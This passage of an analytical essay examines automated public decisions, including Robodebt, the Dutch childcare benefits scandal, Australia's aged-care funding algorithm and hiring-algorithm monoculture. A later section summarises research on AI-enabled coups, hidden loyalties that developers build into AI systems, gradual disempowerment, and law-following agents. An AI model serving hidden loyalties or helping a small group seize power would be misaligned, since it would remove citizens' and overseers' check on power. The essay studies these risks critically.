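The second row of the table supports placing more emphasis on the rule than on the automation. Staff had some part in those cases, and about 9,900 of the findings were still wrong. Counting silence as evidence of fraud would have been a bad rule whether staff or software applied it, and the agency could have protected both groups by dropping it.

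### Robodebt: a bad rule and a missing check

Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* compares several Australian programmes that used a computer to make part of a decision. The best known is Robodebt, which began automating the recovery of welfare debts in 2016.

The software compared the income people had reported each fortnight with tax office records of their annual income. It divided the annual figure by 26 and used the result as their income for every fortnight. Someone who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would average A$500. Their claims for the months without work would then look false, even if they had reported every payment correctly.

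Compliance officers had previously examined such mismatches one at a time and could ask employers for pay records, though they sometimes used averages too. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt, often with payslips several years old.

The averaging and the missing checks were separate faults. Averaging was unlawful because a person's entitlement depended on what she earned in each fortnight, which an annual average can't show. The government conceded this in court in November 2019. An officer who calculated a debt by hand in the same way, with no other evidence, would also have broken the law. Fixing either fault would probably have prevented most of the false debts, because an officer with the payslips would have seen that the average was wrong, and software with accurate fortnightly pay records could have calculated most debts correctly without an officer.

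Automation also increased the department's caseload, from about 20,000 cases examined a year to as many as 20,000 started a week under Robodebt. The scheme unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. At the old rate, officers would have needed more than 21 years to examine that many cases. A matched pair would not capture this growth, which was much of automation's effect in Australia. The growth explains how an unlawful method reached so many people so quickly, though not why the debts were unlawful.

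Better human judgement elsewhere could have stopped the scheme. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful, but officials went ahead. Members of the appeals tribunal, who could not end the scheme themselves, later rejected averaged debts in individual cases. The department accepted each ruling only for the case concerned and kept the scheme running.

### The Dutch scandal, where officials stayed

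The Dutch childcare benefits scandal severely harmed tens of thousands of parents, even though officials were involved throughout. The tax authority wrongly accused parents of fraud and ordered them to repay benefits, in some cases tens of thousands of euros. Many families fell deep into debt. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

From 2013, a model gave benefit applications a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores. They didn't learn why an application had scored highly, so they lacked some of the information that meaningful involvement requires, but the score didn't stop anyone's benefit by itself.

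Much of the damage came from an all-or-nothing rule. If a parent received €12,000 for childcare and couldn't prove she had paid the last €300 of her own share, the tax authority could demand the whole €12,000. Officials applied this reading of the law for years, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. In 2017, a legal adviser inside the tax authority warned that it had acted unlawfully towards one group of parents and should compensate them, but her managers didn't act.

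The tax authority hadn't removed human judgement, so removing it can't explain any of this harm. The scandal is strong evidence that people who worry about autonomy may have misidentified the source of the danger. It also gives less reason to hope that a person who reads the file will soften a harsh rule, since these officials enforced it.

The case doesn't show that autonomy is harmless, though, because software that sent the demands itself might have done the same damage faster. The model also had some power of its own, because it influenced whom officials scrutinised. Suppose one file in ten contains a small mistake, whatever the applicant's nationality. If officials check half the files in one group and one in twenty in another, they will find ten times as many mistakes per person in the first group. Even if each official then applied the rule impartially, the first group would suffer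 far more.

### Payments cancelled without the discretion the law required

In another Australian case, software cancelled job seekers' income support without the human judgement the law required. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported on the cancellations in August 2025. The International Ombudsman Institute's *AUSTRALIA* (2025) describes automatic decisions to cancel payments without considering the person's circumstances. Parliament had changed the law in 2022 so that an official could take those circumstances into account, but the agencies didn't update the system. It cancelled payments to 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024.

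The department responsible, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), accepted every recommendation, according to its *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025). A second report followed that December. In DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025), the department accepted the recommendations that concerned it and said it shared responsibility for some of them with Services Australia, which pays benefits.

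The legal wrong here came entirely from the lack of a human decision. Like the drivers Uber suspended, the job seekers had a right to have someone consider their case, whether or not they would have won. The lack of a human decision also caused an unknown part of the financial harm, because an official who considered a person's circumstances might still have cancelled the payment.

An out-of-date system needs a different remedy from an out-of-date staff manual, although either might have led to the same mistake and one could still call this an ordinary software fault. An agency can email its staff about a new discretion, but a simple program can't apply an instruction such as "consider the person's circumstances". The agency has to put a person back into the process or write a fixed rule that covers the circumstances in advance. The Australian government chose a fixed rule for aged care.

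### Aged-care assessors who can't change the result

Support at Home, which funds home care for older Australians, started on 1 November 2025. An assessor visits or phones the applicant and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then sets the level of funding, and a second algorithm sets the applicant's priority in the queue. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the funding algorithm as rules-based, meaning that it applies fixed criteria to the answers. Under the previous programme, assessors had a lot of discretion over the level of care they approved.

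Assessors still do most of their old work. An official told a Senate hearing that assessing someone with complex needs could take up to three hours, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. A second person, the assessment delegate, formally makes the decision. The delegate can check that the assessor has filled in the tool properly, but can't change the funding level that comes out. The delegate is a gate by Baum and Laux's test, because no decision takes effect without a delegate, but has to approve the result even when they think it is wrong.

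Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law show that in October 2025 the department told assessors to use the software's override function only for short-term care, such as end-of-life support, and for residential care. They must accept the computed level for ongoing home care. The department's legal reason was that the new rules set out the criteria for each level and leave no room for a different one. It also planned to monitor overrides and to raise any that broke the guidance with the assessors' employers.

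The government's ban on overriding the IAT saves hardly any staff time, because the assessor has already spent hours with the applicant. This is unusual, since agencies often automate to save staff time. The arguments for the ban have to rest on better or fairer results, or on control of spending.

### What the algorithm counts

The funding algorithm first considers the person's functional abilities, such as washing and dressing, then how well their existing help meets those needs, and finally "compounding factors" that make the case more complex. Assessors can write notes in free-text fields, but the algorithm doesn't use these notes. Officials told the Senate that they help assessors write a support plan once the funding level is known. The letter from Anna Pell's consultant would probably end up in a field like this, where the caseworker could read it but it wouldn't affect the funding.

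The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) argues that the algorithm's first layer has too much influence. A person with dementia may be physically able to shower but need someone watching to do it safely. The algorithm may direct this person towards a lower level before it accounts for cognitive impairment. An assessor can see the danger and describe it in the notes, but can't raise the level.

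The priority algorithm has a simpler version of the same problem. A person needs five points to count as urgent. Living alone earns one point, cognitive impairment one, and an urgent need for home support two. Someone with dementia who lives alone and urgently needs help scores four, one short of the urgent category. At the end of 2025, only 129 of the 131,366 people in the queue were in that category. The assessor has no way to say that the points leave something out, though the government could defend a strict threshold as a way to reserve the fastest help for very few people.

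In June 2026, the government changed the rules so that anyone diagnosed with motor neurone disease, which can progress very quickly, automatically gets five points. This shows that officials can fix a bad rule without bringing back human override. But people with the disease had to wait for a general rule change, whereas an assessor with authority could have dealt with each case on the day. People with other fast-moving illnesses would need another amendment.

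Some faults would remain even if assessors could override the result. The department says about 24% of assessments took place by phone. Many assessors have told the Inspector-General that older people understate how much help they need. An assessor has little chance of noticing this over the phone, and one who doesn't notice it has no reason to override the result.

### Was the tool ready to decide alone?

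The department has repeatedly pointed out that it built the algorithm on more than 22,000 assessments collected in a three-month trial in 2023. It hired the consultants Taylor Fry to review the trial data. In their report, which is among the released papers, they mainly judged whether the data were good enough to build a system that would work alongside human funding decisions. They said it was outside their scope to examine whether the system would perform well enough to replace the human decision-maker. They also thought it prudent to run this kind of system for a period before letting it affect funding.

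The consultants also noticed gaps in the data. Assessors had used the incontinence and depression scales with fewer than 3% of participants, probably because few people met the criteria for them. They had also rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to. The trial therefore collected little early data in the area that concerns the Inspector-General, though this doesn't prove that the algorithm underrates dementia.

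Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reports evidence given to the Senate that the department never trialled the algorithm before its launch. The department says it tried out the tool's questions in 2023 and used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to refine the algorithm. Both accounts can be true, because refining a formula with data from assessments, however many, doesn't show what happens when the formula's result is final.

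Another criticism, made in Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire*, is that errors in the tool's 11 clinical tests compound when it combines the results. That can happen, but combining imperfect measurements can also make the total more reliable if their errors point in different directions. The article also objects that no study has shown how well the assessments predict the services people go on to need, and that the algorithm may systematically give people less funding than experts would. This objection is harder to answer, partly because a consistent shortfall wouldn't average out.

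### The government's case for consistency

The department mainly argues that the old system was unfair. Greg Pugh, the official in charge of home support, told the Senate that people with similar needs had received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, assessors put about 20–25% of home care packages at the highest level, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60%. Pugh also said some people had received more than they needed, and cited A$4 billion in unspent funds.

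Differences in health alone are unlikely to explain a gap that wide. But the figures aren't adjusted for need, and some places may have had many more people with severe needs. The unspent money is weaker evidence, because people may leave funding unspent when they can't find a provider. Still, the studies of bail judges give good reason to take the argument seriously. Two people with the same needs shouldn't get different care because one had a more generous assessor.

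The government also has to control a limited budget. An assessor who has just met a frail person has strong reasons to raise the funding level and few to lower it. On 31 March 2026, more than 100,000 people were waiting for an ongoing place in the programme. If overrides raised many people's funding without new money, others might have to wait longer. An override that gives one person too much therefore harms someone who isn't at the assessment. The Inspector-General accepts that funding is limited, but sees the tool as one of several features that ration care in practice.

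These are good arguments for a standard tool but weaker ones for banning overrides, because a tool can provide most of the consistency even if assessors correct some results. If assessors overrode 5% of results, the other 95% would be as consistent as before. The department could require assessors to give reasons for overrides and compare override rates between regions to find large differences. It already planned to monitor overrides to enforce the ban.

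The ban may also lead assessors to act on their disagreement in ways the department can't see. Assessors choose how to record the answers, and one who thinks the result will be too low could describe the person's abilities more pessimistically. Counsellors in the Polish job centres made similar choices when none of the answers fitted a homeless person. There is no published evidence on how often this happens in aged care. If assessors could override the result openly, there would at least be a record of the change and the reason for it.

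### Requests for review

Applicants who disagree with their funding level have 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it. News reports have said that reviewers changed 13% of the decisions they completed, a figure from the Senate hearing in early 2026. By then the department had received about 800 requests and finalised 181, and it had changed the decision in 24 of those.

Later figures look quite different. Liao reports 989 requests, of which the department had finalised 606 by early June.

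| Outcome | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
| Decision confirmed | 92 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 |
| Outcome not stated | 65 |

The department had therefore changed 22% of the decisions in finalised reviews. The share rises to 59% when counting only the 224 reviews that ended with a decision confirmed or changed. How reliable the tool looks thus depends on whether the withdrawn requests are counted. Some people may have withdrawn because they were satisfied with an explanation, and others because they gave up.

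Sam Rae, the minister for aged care, said at a press conference in August that assessors had carried out about 250,000 assessments in the first half of the year and that fewer than half a percent had led to a request for review (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Minister Butler, doorstop*, 2026). But few people appeal decisions of any kind, so a low rate of requests doesn't show that the unchallenged results were right.

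Requests to the department rose sharply, from 170 in the whole of 2024–25 to 989 in about seven months, roughly ten times the monthly rate. One can't attribute the rise to the loss of human override, because the programme, its funding levels and the fees people pay all changed on the same day.

It is also unclear whether a changed decision means the algorithm was at fault. Reviewers probably have to follow the same rules as delegates, so they may often have changed a result by correcting the answers that produced it. In those cases the assessment would have failed, but the algorithm could have worked as designed.

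### What the Ombudsman found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation into automated aged care assessments in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported it in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) and called human oversight essential. The Ombudsman's report, *Automation and Oversight in Aged Care*, came out on 26 October.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had administered the aged-care assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Assessors couldn't change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and the public couldn't find out how assessment answers led to a funding level. The Ombudsman said that the department had failed to comply with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt.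 One was to give people plain-language explanations, a way to seek review, and access to the rules and algorithms. The other was to have a body monitor and audit automated decisions.

The Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box". A year earlier, a department official had argued in an internal email that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was not a black box. They meant different things by the term. An expert could follow the algorithm's rules and equations, but the published rules left out the equations for the third layer, so outsiders couldn't examine them. The department published more information on 6 October, though the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use it to reproduce a result.

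The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or measure how often people got a wrong one, so it can't show how much harm the ban on overrides has caused. Nobody has published any of the three rates used in the benefit example: *e*, the share of results that are wrong; *c*, the share of wrong results that assessors would overturn; and *m*, the share of right results that they would overturn. The department's officials couldn't tell the Senate how often delegates had challenged a result.

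The evidence does support the narrower view that autonomy makes other faults worse. If the Inspector-General is right about the dementia problem, the fault is in the rule and would exist in an advisory tool too. But the ban on overrides stops an assessor who notices the fault from protecting the person she is assessing.

### Bringing some judgement back

The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The Inspector-General had made a similar recommendation to a Senate committee in July, with a deadline of 31 December 2026. She pointed out that Australia trusts clinicians in other parts of the health system, such as chronic disease management, to decide who needs support.

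The Senate has also supported override. Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, introduced a bill that would let qualified assessors change the result and give people assessed since November 2025 a right to reassessment. According to the Inspector-General's submission, the Senate passed a bill on 2 July to return these decisions to human assessors, although Liao's article describes Ruston's bill as still before the Senate. The law had not changed by late October, when the Ombudsman said assessors still had no authority to replace a result.

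The department only "noted" the Ombudsman's recommendation and pointed to a narrower plan for a review route in exceptional circumstances, which the government expects to have from January 2027. Under the plan Rae announced in July, an assessment organisation could refer a case to the head of the department if the tool had failed to capture the person's needs. Rae has said that clinicians will contribute to these decisions, but in August he was still working out the details.

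This route could work better than a review of borderline scores, because the assessor requesting an exception would have met the applicant and could notice something the tool doesn't measure. But someone further away would make the decision, and the applicant might have to wait for it, after a process that already took a median of 347 days from application to the start of care. How much the route helps will also depend on what counts as exceptional. If dementia with good mobility is common, a route meant for a few unusual cases won't be enough, and the government would have to change the algorithm. An independent review of both algorithms should report in the first half of 2027.

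## When one system replaces many officials

Differences between decision-makers can protect people, although Australia's health department saw those between its aged-care assessors as a fault to remove. When many officials or employers decide separately, someone turned away by one may do better with another, and an order that needs everyone's cooperation may fail because some refuse. A single automated system may offer neither protection, even if it makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces.

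### Ten employers

Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants, and one woman applies to all ten. If they judge her independently, the chance that all ten reject her is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If all ten use the same software with the same criteria, they all reach the same decision about her, so the chance is 1 in 2.

Whether the employers judge applicants independently or share one system, they reject the same number of people, and the average applicant gets five interviews. But with independent judgements almost everyone gets at least two, while the shared system gives half of the applicants ten interviews and the other half none. An auditor who looked at one employer at a time would see no difference.

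Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use the term *algorithmic monoculture* for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop of similar plants. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call the possible result *outcome homogenisation*, meaning that the same people get bad outcomes from everyone they deal with. They measure it by dividing the share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected from the separate failure rates. A value of 1 means that people fail everywhere only as often as chance would predict. In the ten-employer example, the value is 512.

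Decision-makers needn't share a whole system for this to happen. Bommasani and colleagues trained models to predict, for example, whether people in US census data had a job or health insurance. Models trained on the same records were generally wrong about the same people more often than models trained on separate samples, although the two sets of models had nearly identical error rates. The results were mixed when the models shared a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks. The tendency for errors to fall on the same individuals was also stronger than the tendency for them to fall on the same racial groups, so an audit that only compares groups could miss it.

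Employers may lose as well. Kleinberg and Raghavan imagine two firms that each hire one person, in random order. If both use the algorithm's shared ranking, the second firm may have to take the second name on it. If the second firm ranks the candidates itself, it can often hire its own first choice. They prove that the benefit of this independent ranking can outweigh the algorithm's extra accuracy. However accurate human judgement is, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would rationally adopt, even though the two firms would hire better people overall if neither did.

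The proof depends on two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. The firm that chooses second must also do better when the firm ahead of it uses a less accurate ranking. The result doesn't hold for every improvement in accuracy, since two firms sharing a nearly perfect ranking would do better than two relying on fallible people.

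The loss may be small in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much welfare a hiring market can lose when employers share the same algorithmic advice, and concludes that monoculture in such markets seems to pose no serious risk to overall welfare. But overall welfare can stay high even when every employer rejects the same people.

### When an arbitrary rejection becomes a wrong

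Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that a hiring manager who interviews only candidates who wear purple shoelaces wrongs nobody by that alone. They call a decision arbitrary when it serves the decision-maker's own aims badly, but an employer doesn't owe it to applicants to pursue her own profits efficiently. She would wrong them if, for instance, she rejected them for their race or had promised to use other criteria.

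Scale matters because someone whom every employer rejects loses access to an important part of life. Creel and Hellman hold that a harm this large needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. Even an accurate rule may not be justified well enough if its only justification is that it helps the companies using it. Still, every employer may be justified in rejecting some people. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of would-be lawyers who haven't passed the bar exam.

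Creel and Hellman propose making the software less uniform. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and ten are well qualified. One model finds all ten except Alice, and another, equally accurate, finds all ten except Juan. If every employer uses the first model, Alice never gets an interview. If each employer picks one of the two models at random for each decision, her chance of getting no interview from ten employers is again 1 in 1,024, and the employers lose no accuracy.

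This remedy needs no human reviewer, which suggests that the harm comes from sharing a system rather than from letting it decide alone. Ten automated systems could in principle be as varied as ten managers. But rival companies often train their models on the same data, so breaking up a monopoly might not bring much variety.

Unlike a job applicant, Anna Pell can't apply elsewhere, because only one agency pays her benefit. She gets one caseworker, so differences between caseworkers make her result depend on luck without giving her a second chance. The agency must also apply legal criteria, so even one arbitrary refusal would wrong her. Differences between caseworkers help claimants mainly by exposing faults. If the model underrates spinal conditions, some caseworkers will approve those claims anyway, and a supervisor may ask why their results differ from their colleagues'.

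### How far shared advice does the same

An advisory tool can also create a monoculture if reviewers follow it. Suppose the ten employers get the same recommendation on each applicant, and each has a reviewer who independently overturns a share *q* of the rejections, chosen at random. The reviewers also reject the same share of the recommended applicants, so every employer still turns away half. The share of people whom all ten reject is very close to ½ × (1 − *q*)¹⁰.

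| Share of recommendations that each reviewer overturns | Applicants whom all ten reject |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 0.58%, the rate in Poland's job centres | 47% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 50%, the same as ignoring the tool | 0.1% |

If reviewers change almost none of the system's recommendations, employers still reject nearly all the same applicants. But if reviewers overturn one recommendation in ten, the number of applicants rejected by every employer falls by about two-thirds, even though the reviewers choose at random and may make each employer's decisions worse. Inconsistent human review can therefore help people who apply to many employers, even though it is a drawback at any single one. The benefit would be smaller if the reviewers shared the same prejudices, because they would tend to overturn the rejections of the same applicants.

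*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of advice in real use. The company pymetrics screens job applicants by having them play online games. Between 2018 and 2022, its models assessed 3.4 million people for 156 employers and either recommended them or didn't. Positions attracted about 2,400 applications on average, so the researchers think that an applicant who wasn't recommended was very unlikely to get any human attention, though they couldn't observe what the hiring managers did.

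Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. The models failed to recommend 41.8% of applications overall, so only about 3% of these people would have got none if each position had turned people down independently at that rate. Among those who applied for ten positions, 4% got none, though this group had only 522 people. One likely reason for the repeated rejections is that pymetrics kept people's game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so one set of poor results could count against someone in every application they made during that time.

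The lock-out was far from complete. The researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 of them. But people don't apply for every job, and in a simulation where they applied for jobs that similar applicants had also sought, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 1 in 1,000. Ten would have been enough if the models had decided independently.

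For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues examined an experiment in which other researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The rejections were consistent with the companies deciding independently. This comparison may make the algorithms look worse than they are, because the experimenters designed the applications to be about equally appealing, which left the companies little to agree on. Real applicants differ more, and human recruiters would probably agree about some of them too.

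### Different language models, similar choices

If employers used different language models instead of one vendor's software, they would get less variety than one might expect, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

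Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated a market of 20 firms, each of which interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20% received none. Some of these people may have been a poor fit, since all 20 firms were filling the same kind of job.

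In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) investigated where the agreement comes from. They tested ten openly available language models before and after post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. Each model chose between two invented job candidates. The researchers repeated this for 760 pairs, changing one candidate's apparent age, race and sex but not the qualifications. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival.

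Post-training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6% to 17.3%. If ten coin tosses decided each candidate's outcome, the rate would be about 1%. Most of the rise seems to have come from the models agreeing more about qualifications, which is partly an improvement, since employers want the better candidate. The effect of age is harder to defend. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of the older versions of the candidates and 14.5% of the younger ones.

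These figures probably overstate what would happen to a real applicant, because all ten models judged the same two people for the same vacancy. Ten real employers would have different jobs to fill and would compare the applicant with different rivals. The models were also fairly small, with at most 35 billion parameters. But if more accurate models agree more, as Kim and colleagues found, switching to them is unlikely to restore variety in the decisions.

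Interviews also differ from jobs because a person with ten offers can accept only one, so the other nine employers have to go further down their lists. In Kim and colleagues' simulated markets, with 60 applicants and 30 jobs, people who found work got jobs they liked better when all the firms used the same model. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of having time to send many applications. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made a person about twice as likely to find work under a shared model, and about seven times as likely when firms chose at random. The ten-employer example therefore shows who gets considered but exaggerates how many people would end up unemployed.

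None of these studies compares a shared tool that decides alone with the same tool under human review. Together with the arithmetic, their results fit the view that autonomy worsens a problem created by sharing one system. The shared system excludes people, and automation removes reviewers who might have made exceptions for some of them.

### An order that needs many people

Officials' ability to refuse orders matters when someone in charge wants to misuse the system. Suppose a minister orders Pell's agency to cut off 10,000 claimants in a district that voted for the opposition. If the software only advises, 200 caseworkers have to sign 50 benefit denials each. Some might refuse and others might call a journalist, and a minister who expects this may never give the order. If the software decides alone, one engineer could carry out the order that evening by adding the district to the rule.

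*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies this argument to whole states. People who seize power have needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and the risk that they would refuse has been a check on would-be rulers. AI systems that could do this work might allow a small group to seize power without their help. The three authors worry about systems built to be loyal to one leader, about loyalties that developers hide in a system, and about a few people having sole access to the most powerful AI. They are concerned with systems far more capable than benefit software, and they focus more on who controls those systems than on whether a person reviews each decision.

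*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how the same check could be lost without anyone plotting to remove it. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems come to do most of this work, governments will depend less on their citizens, and citizens will have less power to make demands. Each step may be reasonable by itself, as when an agency automates its refusals just to save money.

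Advisory tools preserve this check only if officials can block an order by doing nothing. If the agency's software holds each refusal until a caseworker approves it, staff can resist by working slowly or calling in sick. If the software sends the refusals on Friday unless someone objects, it cuts off all 10,000 people even when staff work slowly or stay home. To prevent that, caseworkers would have to veto each refusal openly and give reasons to a supervisor. An agency can therefore take away much of its staff's power to resist orders without dismissing anyone.

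For now, the argument applies better to some kinds of power than to others. Software can already stop a payment, freeze an account or suspend a driver, but an eviction or an arrest still generally needs people to carry it out.

### How often officials refuse

History gives limited reason to rely on officials to refuse orders. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning describes a German police battalion that killed about 1,500 Jewish civilians under orders in the Polish village of Józefów in July 1942. Beforehand, the commander offered to excuse older men who didn't feel up to it, and only about a dozen of nearly 500 immediately accepted. Browning estimates that 10–20% of those assigned to the shooting got out of it then or later.

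The psychologist Stanley Milgram reported a similar readiness to obey in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963). An experimenter told 40 volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks, and 26 continued to the maximum. In a later version, each volunteer worked beside two actors who refused to continue, and only 4 of 40 gave the maximum shock. This suggests that refusal spreads when people can see it. Caseworkers who each handle their own files are less likely to see a colleague refuse.

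Benefit officials have also enforced harsh rules, as in the Dutch childcare scandal. Robodebt supports the refusal argument more strongly, since it could reach so many people only because officers no longer had to examine each case.

Sometimes a few refusals are enough to stop a coup. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. The plotters needed that unit at that moment and couldn't easily replace it.

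Caseworkers are easier to replace. If 5% of the 200 refuse the minister's order, their 500 files go to the other 190, who each get two or three more, and the order still goes through. But a large staff also provides witnesses. If each caseworker has an independent 1% chance of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If only three engineers know about the order and each has the same 1% chance of telling, the chance falls to 3%.

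The claimants would notice that their money had stopped, but they wouldn't know why. The software might keep a record of the change to the rule, which could be better evidence than a spoken instruction to staff would leave. However, the record would help only if someone outside the minister's control could read it.

An official's refusal can also do harm. In 2015, the Kentucky county clerk Kim Davis refused to issue marriage licences after the US Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples had a right to marry. Software that issued licences automatically would have protected those couples from her. So the value of letting officials refuse depends on whether they or their superiors are more likely to act unjustly.

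### Software that refuses unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that developers design AI agents to refuse to break the law, even when the person instructing them would prefer that they did. They also suggest that the law could place duties on these agents without granting them rights. They worry that agents will otherwise become "AI henchmen", which serve their principal loyally and break the law whenever that helps. They consider such agents especially dangerous in government.

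Such a system could be much more reliable than people. It would have no job to lose, and if it worked as intended, it would refuse every unlawful order instead of one in ten. But it would bring back the problem of monoculture. Suppose 1,000 officials each have an independent 10% chance of refusing an order. About 100 of them will refuse. If a single system with a 10% chance of refusing replaces them all, the average number of refusals is the same, but there is a 90% chance of no refusals. Anyone who could alter the system could switch off every refusal at once, and a government that wants to break the law may well control the people who maintain its software.

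It would help to use systems from several developers, as long as their faults weren't too similar, and to give an independent body control over changes. Davidson and colleagues also recommend checking AI systems for hidden loyalties. These measures all depend on people outside the government's direct control, so they move the human check elsewhere without replacing it.

The proposal also needs software that can recognise an unlawful order. A program that compares savings with £16,000 can't do this, and neither could the software that made Michigan's fraud findings. A capable agent might have objected to Robodebt's income averaging, but only by rejecting its own department's reading of the law. It would probably have enforced the Dutch repayment rule, which a court upheld for years.

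### From individual harm to catastrophe

For Kulveit and colleagues, a catastrophe means that people permanently lose their influence over the institutions that govern them. Wrongful refusals alone don't add up to this, because even hundreds of thousands of false debts can end with a court case and repayments. The harms would also have to weaken people's ability to correct them. Someone who has lost their job, credit and benefits can't easily hire a lawyer or go on strike. If a government can take these away from its critics with little effort, other people may keep quiet.

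The route from Pell's refusal to a catastrophe of this kind would have roughly five steps:

1. Agencies and companies let software carry out more of their decisions about income, work and credit.
2. Many of them come to rely on the same few systems, or on systems that one body can change.
3. The people in control use these systems against their opponents, or neglect citizens they no longer need.
4. Police forces and armies also automate, so that physical force no longer depends on many people's cooperation.
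5. Courts, elections and protests can no longer reverse what has happened.

There is good evidence for the first step, and the hiring studies provide some for the second. The third has many historical precedents, but nobody in Michigan, Australia or the Netherlands was using software to seize power. The fourth depends on machines that can do the work of police officers and soldiers, and on governments choosing to use them without keeping people in command of separate units.

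The fifth step is the weakest. People in all three places eventually stopped the harmful practice even though much of the administration was already automated, but they stopped it too late for many families.

Kulveit and colleagues could reply that judges, journalists and voters still had their power in these cases, so the outcomes are weak evidence about a state that no longer needs its citizens. That is a fair point, but it means the fifth step rests on an argument about incentives, with no observed case to support it. Human review of individual decisions would also block only part of the route, because a government could keep a caseworker on every benefit claim and still automate its army.

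## Whether an accurate automated decision can still wrong someone

Most of the harm described so far came from mistaken refusals or from refusals that repeatedly shut out the same people. An applicant whom the agency correctly refuses has suffered neither, but he may still object that no person made the decision. If he is right to object, automating the decision wronged him in a way that a more accurate model couldn't fix.

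### Two identical refusals

Suppose two more people, Marsh and Odell, claim the same benefit as Anna Pell. Both have recovered from back injuries and can work full time, so neither qualifies, and their files match in every detail that matters. A caseworker refuses Marsh's claim after spending half an hour on her file, while the software refuses Odell's overnight. Both receive letters giving the same true reasons, as the law requires, and both can appeal to the same tribunal. Over a year, the caseworker and the software are equally accurate.

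Odell can't complain of an error, a poorer explanation or a slower remedy. Creel and Hellman's argument about people whom every employer rejects doesn't distinguish his case from Marsh's either, since she also has only one agency to apply to. If he has a complaint that she doesn't, it must be about who, or what, made the decision.

Perhaps someone who is correctly refused by a machine has no complaint. Nobody feels wronged because a cash machine, rather than a clerk, declines a withdrawal from an empty account. Automatically refusing a benefit to everyone with more than £16,000 in savings is similar, but judging whether someone's back can withstand a day's work is less so.

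Solove and Matsumi would doubt that the two refusals are alike. They argue that machine decisions differ in kind from human ones because machines give weight to what people can count and leave out the rest, much as a ranking of law schools does. On this view, the caseworker considered whether Marsh could work, while the software measured how closely Odell's record resembled the records of people who had failed the test. This describes the agency's model fairly, but it is an objection to the score, and it would apply equally if a caseworker relied on the score to refuse Odell.

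### Power without a check

The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave is unfree even under a master who never gives an order. The master could interfere whenever he liked, and the slave has no means of stopping him. Pettit calls this domination. The idea allows someone to object to power without showing that anybody has misused it, which is what Odell needs. His argument would run as follows:

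1. Holding power over people who can't check it wrongs them, even if the holder uses it well.
2. The agency has power over both applicants, because it can give or withhold £600 a month.
3. Marsh has some check on that power, because she can question the caseworker and ask her to think again before she refuses.
4. Odell has no such check until his refusal has taken effect.

In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) measures power by its degree (how much the holder can do to someone), scope (how much of that person's life it covers) and concentration (how many people are subject to it). Marsh and Odell face power of the same degree and scope. The concentration differs because each caseworker makes the final decision on only a few claims, while whoever controls the software makes it on all of them.

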